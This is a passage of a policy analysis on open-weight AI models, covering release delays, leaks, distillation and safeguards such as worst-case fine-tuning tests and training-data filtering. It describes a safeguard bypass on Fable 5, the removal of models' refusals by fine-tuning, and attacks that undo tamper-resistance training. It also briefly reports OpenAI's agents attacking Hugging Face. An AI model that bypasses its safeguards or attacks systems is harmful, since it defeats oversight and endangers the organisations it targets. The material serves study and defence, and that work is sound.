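NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet did. In cybersecurity, it thought open weights might add most in the near term to the risk of phishing and similar deception. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, or to say that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, set thresholds and be ready to act if models crossed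 them.

NTIA also saw drawbacks to restricting open weights too early. Restrictions would hinder research, including safety research, and might push investment abroad, while other countries could keep publishing them. Restrictions could also fail to cover some harmful models, because the order applied to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and the image generators that people use to make sexual abuse material are far smaller.

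NTIA acknowledged that, with monitoring, the evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights might appear only after someone had published them. Its partial remedy was to use closed models as an early warning, since open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities later. This works only if the government tests closed models thoroughly and acts before open ones catch up.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* records. Some of the monitoring now happens anyway. For example, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published the weights. NTIA's finding about weapons needs re-examining, because open-weight models now beat experts on written biology tests, although nobody has shown that they enable beginners to do the laboratory work.

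The most important change for American policy is who publishes the models. In 2024, NTIA's examples of companies that published weights were mostly American, such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026, and argues that the United States should build safer ones of its own. The US government therefore has less power to prevent publication than it had in 2024, although it now has more evidence of danger.

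China could itself limit open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, its leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as a sign that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

### What open weights make possible

The strongest argument that open weights help safety research is that some of this research can't be done through a hosted service. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model produces its answers, need to see the calculations inside it. Other researchers need a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that used one to simulate how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have suppressed. Outsiders also notice different problems. In earlier digital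 products, people from the groups that suffered most from a fault often found it after the developer had missed it.

Privacy is an equally concrete benefit. Banks and hospitals may be unable to send data to an AI company, for legal reasons or because the data are too sensitive. With the weights, they can run a model on their own machines and fine-tune it on private records. NTIA notes that security teams do the same, using models to look for signs of an attack in confidential data.

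Open weights also save money. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing to train the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and Meta let others build on the models for free. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so customers can choose the cheapest host, and people who never download the weights may also benefit from the competition. Webster says OpenAI and Anthropic face lower-priced rivals that customers can run and adapt themselves.

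The value of all this is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and relied on comparisons, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run. Software that people have built on for decades may be a poor guide to models that become outdated within a year.

Closed models also give their developers power, because the developer alone decides what the model will discuss or refuse. That matters more as people come to rely on such models for news, advice and work. If the weights are public, a university, a newspaper or a government can apply different rules without asking permission. Customers who can switch to a model they run themselves are also less vulnerable if a company raises its prices or shuts out their country.

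Dependence on a few models also creates a technical danger, because thousands of products that rely on the same model may all fail in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because those computers used similar processors. Open weights should reduce the danger because people can adapt them in different ways, though a fault in a popular open-weight model can also spread to models adapted from it.

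Some concentration in the AI industry remains even when developers publish their weights. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and their rivals depend on them to keep publishing. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect open weights to reduce the market power of the few companies that make AI chips. They also point out that developers of closed models learn from their users' conversations, while developers of open models mostly don't see theirs.

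Benefits should be judged the same way as risks, by what open weights add, and NTIA's definition covers both. A cheap hosted model would give many small businesses most of what they want. The case for openness is strongest for research on a model's internal workings, fully private use and protection from being cut off, because these are harder to get without the weights.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

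*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, combined these arguments. It had 25 signatories at first, many of which stood to gain commercially from free models. By 2 August it had 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they also see danger in relying on a few closed models, which "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a handful of companies supply everyone, each becomes a single point of failure. They say open weights let many people look for faults and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to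 avoid "premature restrictions".

Supporters of open weights rely heavily on the history of open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which many people consider more secure because anyone can inspect it. The comparison is only partly valid, because programmers can often find a program's faults by reading its source code, but nobody can yet read billions of weights that way. Researchers can still test an open-weight model more freely than a closed one, and sometimes find out why it misbehaves.

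Their proposal to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" is also harder to apply than it sounds. It would stop governments from restricting models based on speculation, which is a reasonable worry given how GPT-2 turned out. But if a harm has to occur before anyone acts, the weights that made it possible will already be public. *Beyond the Binary* similarly points out that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove that the models are safe.

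Amodei agreed with much of the letter in the statement that Anthropic published three days later. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely in both cases. The signatories had been a little more cautious than this suggests, writing that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

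Outside researchers use open-weight models to develop and test safeguards. However, NTIA warned that experiments on open weights can also reveal new ways to attack closed models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can share weaknesses with closed ones. Publishing such an attack helps anyone who wants to bypass a safeguard.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also finds little evidence about how well society's defences against AI-related harm work. This lack of evidence weakens confident claims on either side and supports Amodei's view that testing should settle the question.

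Testing could still amount to a ban, because hardly any capable open-weight model would pass today if regulators required safeguards that no user can remove. In the headline of his response, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Amodei doesn't specify a passing standard in his statement, so it's unclear how many open-weight models his proposal would allow.

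### When small increases add up

Comparing a new model's risk with the existing level is misleading if that level keeps rising. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk of some harm by 10%, and everyone considers a 10% rise acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was, although nobody agreed to an increase that large. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They found that AI developers use many different baselines for their models, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

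Comparing each model with those already available can also make it seem that no company is responsible for an increase in risk. If three companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its model added almost nothing because the other two were available anyway, even though together they caused the whole increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies might each behave recklessly because they expect their rivals to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, objects more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk has become a way to justify unacceptable risks.

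*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, adds that standards could collapse suddenly if one company weakens its safeguards and several others follow. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so each further model without good safeguards adds to the total, even though the companies might believe that it changes nothing because a dangerous model is already available.

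Other industries often set absolute limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues also cite a European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, which looks more like a limit on marginal risk. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to the copies of earlier models that people still have.

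AI developers can't simply adopt aviation's approach, which relies on long records of how aircraft parts fail. Nobody can calculate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic with similar confidence. Estimating how much risk a model adds is usually easier than estimating the total risk, which helps explain why the idea of judging models by added risk is popular.

One remedy is to keep the point of comparison fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The choice matters for a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gives an attacker far more help than the tools of 2023 did. Compared with Claude Mythos 5, which did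 about as well in AISI's hacking tests, it differs mainly in that attackers can use it without safeguards or monitoring.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for a stricter rule for open weights, because a developer can withdraw a closed model it has misjudged but cannot recall weights it has released. The paper therefore rejects any policy that approves an open-weight model by comparing it with the previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope". It suggests a margin of safety instead, such as a limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. Today's best open-weight models are well past that limit on written biology tests.

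The objection applies more to a government's rules than to a single developer's decision. A developer that withholds a model no better than one already public prevents little harm, as OpenAI recognised in 2019 when it released the second-smallest GPT-2. A government sets rules for a series of models, so it needs to know how far total risk has risen. NTIA's third condition counts only the risk that future models add to those already public, so it could let total risk climb with each release, as Raman and colleagues describe. NTIA saw this danger and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

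Tse and colleagues' proposal has a similar problem. It would reserve the most intensive tests for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. But closed models keep improving, so a model that would get those tests in spring might not get them in autumn, even though it is no safer.

### If closed models are misused anyway

Defenders of open weights can object that people misuse closed models too, so critics may be blaming openness for a problem that all AI shares. The signatories of the July letter gave no examples, but there are many. A man in Addis Ababa used Claude and GPT-5.2 to break into companies, and users had Grok undress women in photographs.

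Such cases lower the estimate of what open weights add. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models should be compared with closed models as they really are, including safeguards that fail. If a hosted model would have helped an attacker just as readily, the attacker gained little from having the weights.

But safeguards can prevent some misuse without stopping everyone. NTIA notes, for example, that the provider of a hosted model can add safety examples when a customer fine-tunes it. Open weights add the misuse that such measures would have prevented. Nobody has measured how much that is, but the case of BOSSAI's Taiwanese operator, whom hosted models refused to help, shows that there is some. The difference in risk between open and hosted models can also grow over time, as it did when xAI restricted Grok's undressing feature for everyone.

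Another version of the objection is that closed models pose a danger that doesn't come from customers. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from leading labs using AI to build ever more powerful AI, until nobody can contain it. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks that current open-weight models are not capable enough for this and that other developers lack the computing power. Fears among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic about their own unreleased models lend the argument some support.

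Even if this argument is right, it is about which danger to tackle first and does not reduce the risk from open weights. The two dangers are also connected, because open-weight models have tended to gain the same abilities as the leading labs' closed models some months later.

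## How long does withholding a model delay others?

Since 2019, comparable weights have become public between four months and a little over two years after a lab announced a model it withheld. The delays below run from that announcement to the month when anyone could download a similar model.

| Withheld model | Announced | First comparable public weights | Delay | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
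| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Same size, similar scores on most tests |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 months | Nearly the same size, somewhat lower scores |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months | Similar kinds of picture |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Similar scores in knowledge, maths and coding |
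| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Similar scores in maths and coding |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 7 months | Attacks on simulated networks |

Some of these comparisons are loose. BLOOM was slightly weaker than GPT-3, and Meta had sent a closer match, OPT-175B, to approved researchers two months earlier. Image generators had no agreed test, so the DALL·E 2 row rests on people's impressions of the pictures. The delay for GPT-4 depends on the test. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, open-weight models had caught up with the original GPT-4 by April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

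OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and released the full version in December. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 matched the full version, so the delay was four months counting from the preview, or less than seven weeks counting from the full release. R1 also cost about a thirtieth as much as o1, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Mythos row covers only one skill, and AISI made the comparison with Mythos 5, a slightly later model.

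These delays apply only to weights, since anyone could pay to use GPT-4 or o1 from the start with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Withholding the weights therefore mainly delayed unsupervised use. A lab's lead is also longer than the table shows, because labs finish models before they announce them. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before announcing it.

The long delay after GPT-3 probably had more to do with cost and lack of interest than with secrecy. OpenAI had described the model in a paper, but few organisations wanted to spend millions of dollars on a copy until ChatGPT became popular.

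### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and looks up when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI reported in May that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, up from about three months in October 2025.

For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the lag of any single model is a rough figure, and the average across models is more reliable.

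Other measures give different lags for the same model. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in hacking, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

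Public tests probably overstate the ability of open-weight models. CAISI has a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Developers cannot have trained on it. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Their scores were closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing reported bugs, at 75.3 and 87.1. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

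For most private users, the relevant delay lasts until they can run a model of similar ability on their own hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

### Reproduction, leaks and theft

Other developers usually catch up by building their own model. A published paper helps them, as it helped the students who copied GPT-2, but so does just knowing that something works. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. DeepSeek still produced a rival model within months, then published its weights and a description of how it was trained.

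Leaks end the delay much sooner. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after the hosted service opened. Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Within two weeks, hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had turned the same version into a chatbot for less than $600.

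In both cases the developer had already sent the weights to outsiders. So had Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked a model. There is no public record of GPT-4's or Claude's weights appearing online. Keeping weights on a company's own servers therefore seems to prevent such leaks fairly well, but sending them only to approved users often does not.

Theft is harder to assess because a successful thief may keep quiet. A government that stole a model's weights would have little reason to publish them, so it could have the model without any visible change in how long others waited. The victim may also keep quiet. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. The public learned of this more than a year later, from the *New York Times*.

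### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a company needs only an account with the rival, or many accounts if the rival is watching for distillation. The Stanford chatbot was a small example, since its builders had an OpenAI model write the 52,000 training examples.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor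 among several.

The public evidence doesn't settle how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.2. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' questions. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for only seven weeks when GLM-5.2 appeared. That is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to have supplied most of what GLM-5.2 learned.

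Distillation also copies only what appears in the original model's answers. The Decoder suggested that this may explain Kimi K3's trouble with exploits. If so, keeping a model away from the public slows imitators more than keeping its weights private does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so outsiders had little chance to collect its answers. When the company released Fable 5 to the public, rivals could question a model of the same class, although its filters blocked advanced hacking.

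### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find them. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But it thought that no developer could yet prevent every bypass, so blocking models for having one would stop almost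 all new releases. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers the day after the order and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the timing was a coincidence. The release still made the withdrawal look pointless, especially after the security company Semgrep published test results under the headline *We have Mythos at Home* (2026).

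Semgrep tested how well models find one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user another person's records because it never checks who is asking. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, averaged 32% with older models. Semgrep did not test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run". The software around the model mattered more than the model itself. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in one setup and 61% in Semgrep's own, which directed it to the relevant parts of each program.

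CAISI's tests are a better guide. They also left out the two withdrawn models, but they included Mythos Preview, which is in the same class.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
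| School competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was clearly not a substitute for Mythos 5 in serious security work. It was a closer substitute for Fable 5 in some everyday jobs, and ranked second to it on a leaderboard for building websites, but the gap was large for office documents. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives ratings of 1,587 for Fable 5 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2 on a test of reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Under the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 86% of the time.

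Most customers who lost Fable 5 had better replacements than GLM-5.2, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained on sale. GLM-5.2 appealed more to people who had just seen the US government cut off foreign users and wanted a model that nobody could switch off.

Although GLM-5.2 was the weaker model, it may have been more useful to criminals who couldn't get past the filters against hacking that Anthropic put on Fable 5. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks with its safeguards in place, and it refused none of them. Withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep these criminals from using GLM-5.2.

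### What Project Glasswing's partners repaired

A delay is useful if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026 so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

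Mozilla's result is the best evidence that early access helped, because it is a count of flaws repaired, while for most partners Anthropic published only the number found. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less reliable, since Mozilla may also have searched harder or become better at using such models.

Repairs went far more slowly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 (6%), by the Cloud Security Alliance's count. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of these, and maintainers had fixed 629 (12%). At the average pace since May, fixing the remaining reported flaws would take nearly four years.

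The pace of repairs is limited by the people who have to confirm that each flaw is real, write it up, and design and test a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies with paid staff did better on their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Some of this work therefore did not require a withheld model.

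Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company's summary page listed 421 fixed flaws in September, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these numbers. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

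The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but without them outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws would have mattered to an attacker.

Defenders need enough time to install repairs as well as write them. Open-source developers often publish a fix in the program's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the change to find the flaw while users are still vulnerable. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into attacks that worked after a single click, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

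So the seven months before open weights reached the level of Mythos Preview helped Firefox a lot, and probably other large partners too. They did much less for small open-source projects and for organisations that are slow to install updates. Much shorter delays achieve much less. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill. Maintainers need about that long to fix one serious flaw.

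Attackers also use the time gained by withholding a model, and they may adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, says a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic, because a defence that works once can protect millions of others. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Defences can spread this way, but only as fast as organisations install them, and hospitals are slow to do so.

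### Why a delay buys less in biology

Defenders can use a withheld model to find the software flaws that an attacker would look for. Once they repair a flaw and users install the update, anyone who gets a similar model later can't exploit that flaw.

In biology, defenders have no such list of repairs. A model might identify a dangerous change to a virus, but nobody can immunize people in advance against every virus that someone might build. Vaccine developers usually have to know which virus they are facing, so most of their slow work can begin only after an outbreak.

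Some defences work against many viruses and can start early, such as DNA screening, stockpiling protective masks and improving ventilation in public buildings. But refitting a country's schools and hospitals would take years, so a lag of four to eight months would cover only a small part of the work. A delay therefore mostly postpones the danger in biology, while in software it also gives defenders time to remove some of it. The delay still helps because fewer people have the ability in the meantime, but it ends when somebody publishes comparable weights.

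For written advice on laboratory work, the delay has largely ended. UK AISI found that closed models first wrote workable laboratory procedures in late 2024, and that by 2025 the best were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why an experiment had failed. Open-weight models now also beat experts on written tests of practical virology. Withholding the next closed model cannot delay access to abilities that people can already download, though it may still delay access to stronger ones, such as reliably designing a new virus.

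## Can a model be tested and altered so that its weights are safe to publish?

Withholding a model usually delays others by only months, so a developer may prefer to reduce the danger and then publish it. The developer can test what the model could do after someone else has altered it, and can try to build the model without its most dangerous abilities.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers had usually judged the safety of an open-weight model by how often it refused harmful requests. This measures only the released version, which a malicious user is likely to change. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tested the model by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

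*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an adversary that understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. It can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it can do a lot of further training on a published one. OpenAI simulated this adversary using its own best training methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until the model refused almost none of them, without making it less capable. Then it trained one copy on biology problems and web browsing, and another on hacking puzzles.

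OpenAI gave the biology copy four tests of its own:

| Test | What the model has to do | Result after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is seldom written down | One point better than o3, OpenAI's closed model |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Better than experts, who score about 20%, but worse than o3 |
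| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Worse than o3 and than good experts, who score 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in procedures that are not online | Worse than o3, but better than other open-weight models |

The published version of gpt-oss scores about zero on the Gryphon test because it refuses to answer, so a test of that version alone would have missed the ability. On four further tests by SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

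Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and held back the professional-level ones for the test. The model's score on these rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Neither the model nor o3 completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security and came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

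### The decision to publish, and what the test could miss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company had to settle two questions before release. The first was whether an adversary could retrain the model to reach "high" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions fell short. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and published the weights.

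OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss. If it had, they might have matched or beaten gpt-oss, which would mean the release added even less risk than the comparison suggested. But OpenAI warned that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

The estimate of the worst gpt-oss could do is less reliable. OpenAI's training sets were small, and its hacking puzzles included no real, previously unknown flaws. OpenAI used simple tools, although earlier studies had found that dividing the work among several agents improves results. A year later the hacking group Vapor Panda was attacking organisations with a multi-agent program. OpenAI also did not try putting back the dangerous documents it had removed from the training data. Anyone can try such methods on published weights for as long as copies exist, so a worst-case test measures only the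 worst that a skilled team could manage at the time.

Zhang wants developers to state their assumptions about the adversary before they test, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. These assumptions would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description of its adversary was unusually explicit about skill, equipment and money but set no limit on time, which matters a great deal because published weights cannot be recalled.

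### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI tried a fairly mild form on gpt-oss. It reused its filters for material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. With the refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well in biology. This is not very surprising, since a model can learn a lot from half a dataset.

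O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested much stricter filtering. The group, from the research organisation EleutherAI and UK AISI, built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms that are common in texts on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these to need further checking.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those it rated as too close to the dangerous subject.

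The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Even with the second stage, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need to know. The model trained on unfiltered text got about half of the questions right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated subjects.

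The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, whereas refusals can be removed with very little work.

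This evidence covers only small models and factual knowledge, though. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and someone with more text and computing power could train them further. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether such models could infer dangerous knowledge from the harmless documents that remain. A crude filter also discards many harmless documents, which could make the model less useful to a vaccine researcher.

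The most practical weakness is that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects much less against someone who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them than against someone who relies on the model to identify what to look for.

### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers have tried to make a finished model hard to modify. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. Another disturbs those calculations to provoke harmful answers, then trains the model not to give them.

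So far these methods have been easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers in earlier work could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. A likely reason is that the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, so a little more training can bring a hidden ability back. One of the better-known methods also made models write less fluently and perform worse on unrelated tasks.

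Circuit breaking did make a model trained on filtered data less able to use dangerous information that someone supplied, which filtering alone couldn't do. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Casper and colleagues think no safeguard can survive enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes too laborious for most people. That offers some protection against a beginner who can barely run a model, but less if one skilled person does the work and publishes the result. People have already removed the refusals from thousands of models and published them.

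### Removing a module before publication

A filtered model is also less useful to people with good reasons to ask about viruses or hacking. A developer could train a full version for them and a filtered one for everyone else, but training a large model twice is very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both versions from one training run. Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

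Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. Each layer sums the outputs of its large core and its active modules, so switching off a module removes one term from the sum. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is the only one active. It always learns from the papers, while the core learns from only some of them (about half in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the core always learns, and sometimes a random module is active too, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

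Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and code, plus a little material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They then switched modules off and measured how well each model predicted text on each subject. Their "compute ratio" compares the result with that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model, and 0.6 means it predicts only as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

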